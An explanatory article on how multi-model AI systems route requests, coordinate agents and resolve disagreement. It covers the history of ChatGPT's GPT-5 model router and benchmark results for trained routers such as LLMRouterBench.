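# Integration and routing in multi-model AI systems: how work, memory and disagreement are managed between specialist models

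## What a multi-model system has to decide

A multi-model system is a product or program in which two or more AI models, or several copies of one model in different roles, contribute to one result. For example, a chat assistant might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or a coding tool might have one model write a change and another review it. The user often sees a single text box, but the software behind it has to pick the models, control what information passes between them, and decide what to do when their outputs conflict.

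Many of these models work as agents. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) adopted the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A tool is any function the surrounding program lets the model call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. In each turn of the loop, the model requests a tool call, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

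*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent as a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function that maps the history of actions and results to the next action. A system with one such agent is a single-agent system, even if the agent has many tools or reviews its own work. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share a memory form a multi-agent system.

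In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a team of agents homogeneous if they all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the workflow. A heterogeneous team uses more than one underlying model. Both kinds can contain specialists. A specialist is a model, or a model with a particular role, tools and instructions, that the designer expects to do one kind of task better or more cheaply than the others.

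### What counts as a router

A router picks which model answers a request, before any model has written an answer. It chooses from the model pool, the set of models the system may call, usually by weighing each model's predicted quality against its price.

Routing can be confused with mixture of experts, a design inside many large language models in which a small gating layer activates only some of the network's subnetworks, or experts, for each input. According to *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026), developers train the gating layer and the experts together, and the set of experts stays fixed afterwards. A router, by contrast, sits outside the models and chooses among finished systems. It can take account of price, delay or whether a supplier's service is up, and its owner can add a new model to the pool at any time.

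A gateway is software through which a company sends all its model calls, so that access keys, billing and logs are in one place. It forwards each call to the model specified by the calling program. With a manual model menu, the user chooses the model. These categories overlap in products. A gateway with a rule for picking the model is a router, and a menu entry marked "automatic" normally has a router behind it.

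### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund because the headphones she bought five weeks ago have stopped working. The shop gives refunds up to 30 days after delivery. Answering her properly requires checking the policy, looking up her order in the database and writing a reply.

Someone has to design how the system decides which model handles this message. A router would read the message and send all of it to one model, perhaps a stronger one than it would pick for "where is my parcel?" *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes routers ranging from simple threshold rules to trained classifiers. Some use only the text of the query, while others also use data on each model's cost or users' feedback.

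An orchestrator is a model or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to workers, controls what information each worker receives, and combines the results. In the shop, it could be a fixed script that runs the policy, database and reply steps in order, or a model that writes a new plan for every message. A cascade saves money on a single step by having a cheap model draft the reply. A check called the quality gate accepts or rejects the draft, and a stronger model takes over only after a rejection. When that happens, the shop pays for two answers and the customer waits for both.

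The system must also decide what each specialist may see. Suppose the orchestrator asks the policy worker whether a refund is due on headphones bought five weeks ago. The worker compares 35 days with the 30-day limit and answers no. Meanwhile, the database worker finds that the headphones were out of stock and arrived only 27 days ago. Both workers reasoned correctly from the information they had, but the orchestrator's instruction left out the delivery date, which determines whether the refund is due. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, describes a similar failure in the company's research product. A vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage led one worker to investigate the car-industry chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

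One remedy is shared state, meaning files, task lists or records that several agents read and change while they work. If both workers write to a common case file, the policy worker can find the delivery date there. But the shop then has to decide who may overwrite an entry, whether the policy worker should also see the customer's address and payment details, and how much of the file to keep for her next complaint.

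Tool access needs the same care. The database worker has to read orders, the reply writer needs no tools, and at most one component should be able to send money. If the reply writer could issue refunds, misreading a customer's message would cost the shop money instead of just producing a clumsy email.

The workers' answers now conflict, and the shop has to choose one. It could let the orchestrator judge, give database records priority over inferences, have the workers exchange arguments, or pass the case to an employee. It could also run several models and take a vote, but voting fails when the models make the same mistake. Three copies of one model that all read "five weeks ago" would probably all refuse the refund. Different models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, which researchers call correlated errors.

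Finally, the system has to keep some record of its work. Provenance records which agent wrote a piece of information, when, and from what source. In this example, it shows that the database worker took the delivery date from the orders table at a certain minute. The trace is the full log of the run, with every message, tool call and result in order. An employee handling a complaint about a wrong refusal can use provenance to see which date the decision rested on, and the trace to see why the policy worker never received the right one. When users reported that Anthropic's agents were missing obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing.

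### Why combine models

Price is the most common reason to use several models. Moslem and Kelleher write that a company using one model for everything will waste money on simple questions if the model is powerful and fail on complex ones if it is small. Another reason is that models of similar rank have different strengths. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that his team ran Claude and GPT models together in production because some models debug better while others are better at visual reasoning or writing tests. He describes real gains in the trickiest cases but gives no figures.

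Another reason to use several models is that they can work in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. For example, the multi-agent system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. However, Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge) as an ordinary chat. On a separate browsing test, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of teamwork.

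A company may also want to avoid depending on one supplier. If its only model goes offline or doubles in price, the company cannot quickly replace it. With a second supplier, it can use a fallback, which means sending a request to another model when the first is blocked or unavailable.

### The case for a single agent

Yan himself was the best-known sceptic. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), he argued that one capable agent with a continuous context is more reliable than a team, because every handoff loses information and every action contains unstated decisions. In his example, agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario, another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to join the pieces. Giving both workers the full original task does not solve the problem, because each still picks a visual style without seeing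 the other's choice.

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same side. They show that one model, switching between role instructions in a single conversation, can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a homogeneous team, provided that the tools behave predictably, the order of steps depends only on the visible history, and both arrangements sample text in the same way. The single model can also use less computation, because it can store its computations for text it has already read and process only what is new at each step, while separate agents read the shared material again. If a refund file grows by 1,000 tokens in each of four steps and a separate agent reads the whole file at each step, the four agents process 10,000 tokens of input in total, while a single agent processes 4,000. The argument does not carry over to heterogeneous teams, because different models cannot share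 these stored computations and do not have the same abilities. Xu and colleagues did find that a single model matched one mixed team, but only in a pilot with two small models and an automatically designed workflow.

Experiments mostly favour the sceptics when the agents are all copies of one model. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single agent and six multi-agent designs on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The single agent got 76.65 percent right. One design, which evolves its agents' instructions, got 79.70 percent but used 1.27 times as many tokens, and the other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent. Some of the loss happened between agents. In one debate-style design, 36 of 371 answers to school mathematics problems went from right to wrong between the first agent's answer and the final one, while 6 went from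 wrong to right. However, on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve searching and handling files, a design with a planner and task executors scored 46.67 percent against the single agent's 37.58, and used fewer tokens. That result comes from one run on a model from April 2025, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, studied when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They compared one agent with four team designs in 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and computing budget equal. On financial analysis, which splits well into parts, a team with an orchestrator improved on the single agent by 80.8 percent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every team design did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax", because agents have to compress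 what they know into messages, and the messages use up computation that a single agent would spend on the task. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of a task set. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in results. If it holds even roughly, teams will improve accuracy on a narrower range of tasks as models get stronger.

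By April 2026 Yan had softened his position. He still advised against several agents writing in parallel, but reported good results when one agent writes and others advise or review. Cognition's review agent found an average of two bugs in each code change Devin proposed, about 58 percent of them severe. The review agent worked best when it started without the coding agent's context, which is hard to reconcile with Yan's earlier rule that agents should share everything.

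This suggests that one agent with three tools would probably handle the refund at least as well as a team, because the job is short and its steps depend on one another. A shop might still divide the work to keep the payment tool away from the model that reads customers' messages, or to let a cheap model write the routine replies, but having more agents is unlikely by itself to improve the answers.

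### Earlier forms of the problem

Choosing a model for a request is a case of the algorithm selection problem, which John Rice set out in 1976. Rice described a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each instance. The task is to find a rule that picks the best algorithm for each instance, using features of the instance that take little computation to measure. A router has the same task, with customer messages as the instances and models as the algorithms. The main difficulty, already present in Rice's formulation, is that the choice has to be made before anyone has seen the result. Language models add a worse difficulty, because the quality of a letter to a customer is much harder to measure than a program's running time.

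The problems of shared state and conflicting answers go back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes independent programs, called knowledge sources, each with one skill such as spotting syllables or parsing phrases. They communicated only through a common database, the blackboard, where each could post or change hypotheses about what the speaker had said. Every hypothesis had a credibility rating, rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound could coexist, and a scheduler ran the most promising action next. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) had already specified explicit links between hypotheses to represent the inferences behind them, an early form of provenance. The single-agent objection also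 applied to Hearsay-II. A rival system, HARPY, compiled nearly all the same kinds of knowledge into one large network. On the same test data it was faster and more accurate, getting the meaning wrong in 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II. The samples were tiny (Hearsay-II's 9 percent was two of 23 sentences), and Erman and colleagues attributed the gap partly to HARPY's wider search and partly to its more thorough debugging, which was easier because HARPY took less computation to run.

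*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how processors in a network with no shared memory or central controller can assign work through bidding. A processor with a task becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement that gives a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best, and the manager awards the contract. In Smith's example, a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic, processor 25 requests sensor data from its area, processor 42 bids with its position and three sensors, and the award names the two it should use. A contractor may split its task and put the parts out to bid, much as a worker in a present-day system may call further workers. Smith's bids listed position and hardware, which a processor can report accurately. A language model's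 bid would have to include an estimate of its own ability, which may be unreliable. Yan reports that when Cognition let a small model decide when to consult a stronger one, the small model was poor at recognising when it needed help.

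## ChatGPT's automatic model switching, 2025 to 2026

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a separate router that decided when to use a stronger model. Until then, paying users had chosen from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that menu a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised "one unified system" that would give "the best answer, every time". OpenAI withdrew the router from free users four months after launch, and from individual subscribers in September 2026.

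### How the router chose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, lists two main models. The fast one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions. The other, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3 and handled the harder problems. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before answering, which costs more and can take minutes. Each also had a mini version that took over once a user reached a usage limit, so a person using "GPT-5" could be getting any of four models.

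The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools the answer would need, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the message. Complexity is probably the hardest of these to judge in advance. "Is 1,001 a prime number?" is short and looks easy, but it is easy to get wrong when answering quickly (1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13). The system card does not explain how the router combined these factors. Developers who paid for GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface could call the reasoning model without a router.

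### What user feedback teaches a router

OpenAI trained the router continuously on what it called "real signals". The system card lists three: when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. It does not give their weights, which matter because the three signals reward different behaviour.

If a user gets a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model, the router probably should have chosen that model first. If a user abandons the reasoning model for the fast one, the wait was probably not worth it. Training the router on these switches therefore rewards choices that users don't change. But at launch only paying users could switch models from a menu, so this evidence must have come mostly from people who already knew that the models differed. Users also switch only when they notice a problem, and they are more likely to notice a 40-second wait than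 a false answer stated confidently.

Preference rates reflect whatever readers like, including tone, length and layout as well as correctness where they can judge it. The rates also depend heavily on how a company collects the preferences. Someone comparing two finished answers side by side will ignore the waiting time, but someone rating a single answer after a long wait may mark it down for the delay.

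Measured correctness can reward right answers only when there is something to check them against, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. This works for mathematics and code, but not for a large part of ordinary chat, such as advice about a difficult landlord, where a router can learn only from users' reactions.

A router trained on user satisfaction can learn to pick the less accurate model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the fast model gets 20 percent of a certain kind of question wrong and the reasoning model gets 5 percent wrong. Users notice a quarter of the errors, and 10 percent of users are unhappy about the reasoning model's delay. The fast model then leaves 5 percent of users dissatisfied (a quarter of 20). The reasoning model leaves about 11 percent dissatisfied, 10 from the delay and a little over 1 from errors. The router therefore learns to pick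 the fast model, even though that model is wrong four times as often.

In general, let *e*<sub>f</sub> and *e*<sub>r</sub> be the error rates of the fast and reasoning models, *d* the share of errors that users notice, and *a* the share of users whom the delay annoys. The reasoning model gets the higher satisfaction only if

*d* (*e*<sub>f</sub> − *e*<sub>r</sub>) > *a*.

With the numbers above, users would have to notice more than two thirds of the errors. Adding correctness to the reward can reverse the result. In this example, correctness would need a weight of about 0.42 relative to satisfaction, and the router's owner would need to be able to measure it on this kind of question.

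Learning from live use is also difficult because the data normally include the result only for the model the router picked. If the fast model answers and the user leaves content, the data don't show whether the reasoning model would have answered differently. The owner can get around this by running both models on a sample of requests, at extra cost.

It is not known whether OpenAI's router drifted towards speed. In its first days, it sent far more people to the reasoning model than had used one before, and OpenAI chose to make the later moves towards speed.

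### A bad first week

The day after the launch, Altman posted about a fault in the router, or "autoswitcher", as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. He acknowledged that the fault had made GPT-5 perform much worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). He promised to improve how the router made decisions and to make clear which model was active.

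That second promise answered a common complaint. Goldman reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented what they saw as a loss of control. Some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether GPT-5 was weak, the router had chosen badly, or a usage limit had moved the conversation to a mini version, and so did not know whether to give up, ask for more thinking, or wait. The confusion also damages the router's training data, since people who do not know that the fast model answered have little reason to try the other one.

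Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined answers that contradicted each other. He could not confirm this, and OpenAI's system card does not mention splitting queries.

Some of the anger had causes other than routing. Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT on the same day, without notice. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and some people had relied on GPT-4o as a friend or therapist. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. It is hard to say how much of the backlash a working router would have prevented.

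On 12 August OpenAI brought back manual control. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, users could choose "Auto", which kept the router, or "Fast" or "Thinking", which bypassed it. GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users. Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got 3,000 messages a week with the reasoning model before ChatGPT switched them to the mini version. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT also began to show which model had written an answer, but only when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button.

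As late as mid-2026, OpenAI still warned on a help page that when the fast setting passed a request to the reasoning model, ChatGPT might not show that it was reasoning if the reasoning was brief. Users who had picked the reasoning model themselves always saw an indication that it was reasoning.

### The rollback for free users

On 11 December 2025, in a note at the end of its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription. They would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice", although it took away the automatic option.

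WIRED published a fuller account five days later, *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025). It cited Altman's statement, made shortly after the launch, that the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from less than 1 percent to 7 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, published by The Decoder, added that use among Plus subscribers rose from 7 to 24 percent. WIRED also cited one unnamed source who said the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers.

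The reported increases may not reflect normal use in later months, because the newsletter SemiAnalysis described them as changes in the number of people who encountered a reasoning model on the first day. The free users' starting point is also hard to interpret. Fortune reported that GPT-5 gave them their first access to a reasoning model, and if they had had little or no access before, much of the rise came from gaining access. The Plus figure is better evidence, because those subscribers could already choose o3, but few were using it. Neither figure shows whether the extra reasoning produced better answers. WIRED's source did not say how large the drop in daily use was or how OpenAI had traced it to the router.

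There are three explanations for the rollback. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return to those plans once the technology improved. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, said users are impatient. Watching "thinking dots for 20 seconds" is not engaging, he argued, and chatbots compete with Google Search, which is very fast. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered, because the slow answers that annoy impatient users are also the ones that cost OpenAI most.

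Still, OpenAI's other decisions suggest that users were impatient. In September 2025 it shortened the default thinking time for Plus subscribers after complaints about slow answers. On 10 January 2026 it lowered two of the thinking settings because "we observed users prefer faster responses", and in early February it reduced the default again. The January change also lowered the "Extended" setting by accident, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, even people who had chosen the model by hand and asked for longer thinking got less of it.

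### Was the router a good idea?

The best argument for the router is that most people never choose a model. The Decoder argued that many do not know the models differ, and that those who do often cannot tell which one suits their question. The Plus figures support this. If free users returned to their old habits after the rollback, about six in every hundred lost a reasoning model that the router would have given them. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people why a slower answer can be worth the wait.

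Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale also told Goldman that a router lets a company upgrade one model at a time without disturbing the others, and get most of the benefit of a larger model without retraining one.

One drawback of the router was that it could send a hard question to the fast model, which might give a bad answer under the flagship product's name. Users who pick the wrong model from a menu at least know what to change.

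A router's owner can also use it to pursue other goals. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would make money from free users by adding a query's commercial value to the router's signals. Users would find such a change hard to detect. There is no evidence that it happened, and the timing counts against the prediction. OpenAI began testing ads on the free and Go plans in February 2026, two months after it removed the router from those plans, and said that ads did not influence answers.

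The case for some automatic model switching for free users is stronger than it might seem from the rollback, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this router picked the right questions for extra reasoning. Outsiders could judge that only if OpenAI published the accuracy of both models on a sample of routed requests.

### One model and a slider

OpenAI had announced in the system card that it would soon merge the two models' abilities into one model. It took the first step in November 2025, when GPT-5.1 Instant began to do some light reasoning on harder questions. But for a while the gap between the models grew. In mid-2026, Scolet15 posted *Which model will be used for 5.6 Instant?* on OpenAI's forum and was told that quick answers still came from GPT-5.5, while the reasoning settings used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching between quick answers and reasoning could therefore change the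 model's generation in the middle of a conversation.

OpenAI completed the merger for ordinary chats on 6 August 2026, almost a year after the router's launch. It announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that for Plus and Pro subscribers "the same model now powers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning". A slider sets how much the model thinks. OpenAI said that moving it up should feel like giving the same model more time, without changing its tone or style. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button that gives it longer to work.

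Automatic switching remained for a few weeks after the merger, as a setting that let ChatGPT raise the thinking level by itself. OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro on 14 September. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the level, according to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

In late November 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat tab to a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. Subscribers choose between Instant, Medium, High and, on the more expensive plans, Extra High. The top setting, Pro, still runs on a separate, larger model, GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users have Luna, but it is unclear which version. OpenAI promised them GPT-6 Luna in its 7 October release notes but still listed GPT-5.6 Luna on its help page in late November.

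Some automatic selection survives:

- On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant selected, and this may use up the user's reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. A setting controls it.
- Enterprise and university accounts have lost automatic switching, except in workspaces with specialised medical routing, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* explains.
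- Subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drop to GPT-5.6 at Medium.
- On any of these plans, ChatGPT may still switch for safety reasons.

A merged model removes the abrupt change between two systems, but someone still has to decide how long it should think about each question. OpenAI has returned that decision to users, and the Plus figures from 2025 suggest that most of them will leave the slider unchanged. GPT-6 may make this matter less, because it can start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. People who dislike waiting can read the first part immediately, so OpenAI has less reason to cut the thinking short.

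## Tests of trained routers: LLMRouterBench and later work

Researchers who build their own routers can test them directly, whereas outsiders cannot check how well ChatGPT's router chose. They put every question to every model in a pool, score all the answers, and count how often a router picks a model that got the question right. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods this way. Four, including a commercial one, did worse than using the best single model (the one with the highest average score) for every question. The other six beat it by less than four percentage points.

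### How a trained router chooses

A router's training data is a large table with a row for each question and a column for each model. Each cell holds the score and cost of that model's answer. The router learns from this table to predict how the models will do on new questions.

When a request arrives, a small language model first turns the text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the vector, the router predicts the quality of each model's answer (often the probability that it will be right) and its cost. It then picks the model with the highest value of

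predicted quality − λ × predicted cost.

The router's owner sets λ, the amount of quality they would give up to save one cent. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of routing in terms of this trade-off, and other researchers use rescaled versions of it.

Suppose the router predicts a quality of 0.70 for a cheap model that costs 1 cent, and 0.85 for a strong model that costs 10 cents. The cheap model then scores 0.70 − λ and the strong one 0.85 − 10λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.15/9, or about 0.017 for each cent. At λ = 0.01 the strong model scores higher, 0.75 to 0.69, and at λ = 0.02 the cheap one does, 0.68 to 0.65. Using the strong model on a hundred such questions costs an extra $9 and gives 15 more right answers, at 60 cents each. An owner who values a right answer at more than 60 cents should set λ below 0.017.

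The formula is easy to apply, but it depends on accurate predictions. If the router wrongly rates the cheap model at 0.80, it will choose that model even at λ = 0.01.

### The main kinds of router

Routers differ mostly in how they predict quality. A nearest-neighbour router finds the stored questions, perhaps five, whose vectors are closest to the new question's, and averages each model's results on them. A clustering router does some of this work in advance. Avengers-Pro, for example, sorts the training questions into 64 groups and records how well each model did in each group. It then sends a new question to the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost in that question's group.

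RouteLLM, an influential design from 2024, chooses between only two models, one strong and one weak. It is trained on preference data, such as votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. For each question, it estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. If the estimate is above a threshold, RouteLLM sends the question to the strong model. Raising the threshold saves money, as raising λ does.

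Contrastive routers such as RouterDC represent both questions and models as vectors. Training moves a question's vector towards those of the models that answered it correctly and away from those of the models that failed. The router then sends a new question to the model with the closest vector. GraphRouter links tasks, questions and models in a network and predicts which links a new question should have.

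All these routers use one quality estimate and one price for each model on a given question. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also takes answer length into account, because shorter answers from the same model cost less. It predicts each model's quality at up to 16 answer lengths, picks a model and a length together, and adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the request. In the example above, suppose the strong model could give an answer of quality 0.80 in a quarter of the usual length, for 2.5 cents. At λ = 0.02 this short answer would score 0.75 and beat the cheap model's 0.68, although the strong model's full-length answer lost.

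Xue and colleagues tested R2-Router on 15 open models. Earlier routers cost four to five times as much as R2-Router to reach an average quality of 0.8. Part of that saving might have come from asking for short answers, so the team also added a request for brevity to the other routers' prompts. R2-Router still matched the most accurate model in the pool at 25 percent of that model's cost, while the two rivals needed 68 and 70 percent. The request shortened the answers, but the rival routers still assigned high costs to the strong models and avoided them.

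### What LLMRouterBench found

Li and colleagues collected 391,645 scored answers to nearly 24,000 questions from 21 existing tests. The answers came from two pools of models. The first had 20 small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the team judged routers for this pool only on accuracy. The second had 13 flagship models with widely differing prices, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the flagship models, the team used ten of the harder tests, in areas such as competition mathematics, repairs to real software, obscure facts and tool use. They trained each router on 70 percent of the questions and had it choose models for the other 30 percent, repeating this five times with different random seeds.

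In the small pool, the best single model was Qwen3-8B, with an average of 68.0 percent. Avengers, the version of Avengers-Pro that ignores cost, reached 71.9 percent without any neural-network training. MODEL-SAT had the same average, but its trainable part has about 14 billion parameters, more than any model it chooses among. EmbedLLM reached 71.2 percent and GraphRouter 70.3, while RouterDC got 61.3, which is 6.7 points below Qwen3-8B.

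GPT-5 was the best single model in the flagship pool. The oracle router in the table below is hypothetical. It picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, and the cheapest of those models if there are several.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Cost of answering the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0 | $126 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6 | $133 |
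| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8 | $150 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | $111 |
| FrugalGPT (a cascade) | 59.7 | $59 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6 | $19 |
| Random choice | 53.5 | $52 |
| OpenRouter (nine of the ten tests) | 49.7 | $82 |
| Best model for each test | 69.2 | $126 |
| Oracle router | 85.7 | $23 |

OpenRouter's automatic router did worst, even though GPT-5 was among the models it could call. On the nine tests it completed, it scored 16 points below GPT-5 and cost 23 percent less. Customers would have got much better answers by simply choosing GPT-5. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the product, but not quite a fair test of its routing method, because OpenRouter uses its own list of models, which customers could not change.

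HybridLLM and FrugalGPT could choose only between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, a far cheaper model that averages 55.7. Both saved a lot of money, so whether they failed depends on the owner's goal. But Avengers-Pro, set to favour low cost, was both cheaper and more accurate than HybridLLM, scoring 58.5 for $7. At another setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7 percent lower cost.

About 70 percent of Avengers-Pro's overall gain over GPT-5 comes from a single test, SWE-Bench, in which models fix real software faults. GPT-5 scored 16.7 percent on it in this set-up, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3 percent. Avengers-Pro learned to send these questions to models other than GPT-5 and scored 35.2 percent. Always using the best model for each test, with no other information about the question, would have beaten every router in the table. The successful routers seem to have learned to recognise little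 more than broad types of question, such as programming or mathematics.

The results on one other test, ArenaHard, look unreliable. In its cheapest setting, GraphRouter scored within 1.2 points of Qwen3-235B on the nine other tests and cost almost exactly the same, so it must have sent nearly everything to that model. Yet on ArenaHard it scored 85.1 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.2. A difference in scoring is a more likely explanation than better routing. Without ArenaHard, GraphRouter's lead over GPT-5 in its most accurate setting shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2, and RouteLLM's from 1.7 to 0.7. Avengers-Pro keeps a lead of 2.3 points.

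### The gap to the oracle

The oracle router scored 17 points higher than the best real router in the flagship pool and 20 points higher in the small pool. Li and colleagues found that much of this gap comes from questions that only one or a few models can answer. On 410 of the test questions, about 12 percent, at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers picked a model that answered correctly on only 24.6 percent of these questions, and EmbedLLM did so on 23.2 percent.

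Suppose only one model in the pool can correctly give the date of an obscure treaty, and that model ranks twelfth overall. A router trained to identify which models are good at history will pick one of the top few and get a wrong answer. To do better, it would need information about which facts this particular model can recall, and the wording of the question may not provide it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routers on five sets of questions. The top five routers differed by only 0.22 points on average, although all of them were 10 to 30 points below the oracle. Simple nearest-neighbour routing was among the best on all five sets. Questions that few models could answer made up 9 to 43 percent of each set but caused 53 to 81 percent of the gap.

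Some pairs of leading routers picked different models for up to 70 percent of questions, but their total scores typically differed by half a point or less because each router succeeded on about as many questions that the other failed. Small differences between routers in published rankings are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Adding models to the pool raises the oracle's score, but with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues found that a few models with high average scores produced a higher oracle score than a random selection of the same size. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more from choosing its pool carefully than from choosing its router.

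### A more favourable result

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that learned routers did 14.6 percent better than the strongest fixed model they tested. Most of the apparent conflict with LLMRouterBench comes from the choice of baseline.

Feng and colleagues used 18 open models of 7 to 671 billion parameters, with no clear leader like GPT-5. Their tests covered general questions, long conversations, images, video and time series. The fixed baselines were always using the smallest model and always using the largest, which was often not the best. The 14.6 percent gain comes from the general questions, where RouterDC scored 80.6 and the largest model 70.3. A medium-sized model may have scored much higher than 70.3, in which case the real benefit of routing was smaller.

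In LLMRouterBench, a router's measured gain depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. Avengers-Pro improved accuracy by 12.8 percent over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive model in the flagship pool, which scored 60.8. That gain is close to Feng and colleagues' figure, but the same router improved accuracy by only 4 percent over GPT-5.

Results from one of Feng and colleagues' own routers support the same conclusion. EloRouter gives each model an overall rating and ignores the question. Averaged over all the non-personalised tests, it scored 44.7, compared with 45.5 for GraphRouter, which came first, and 38.7 for the largest model. EloRouter therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of GraphRouter's advantage over the largest model without using the question. On the general questions, however, EloRouter scored only 64.2, while RouterDC and GraphRouter both passed 80, so those two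 had probably learned something useful about the questions themselves.

The two studies conflict over some routers. RouterDC was best on Feng and colleagues' general questions, but it came last of the five routers in LLMRouterBench's small pool and near the bottom in Lu and colleagues' comparison. In both LLMRouterBench and LLMRouter, the router with the best average came from the team that ran the study. Li and several of his co-authors had developed Avengers, and Feng and Jiaxuan You had developed GraphRouter. This need not reflect bias, since people know best how to tune their own software. But Lu and colleagues, who had developed neither router, found that Avengers-Pro performed about as well as several rivals.

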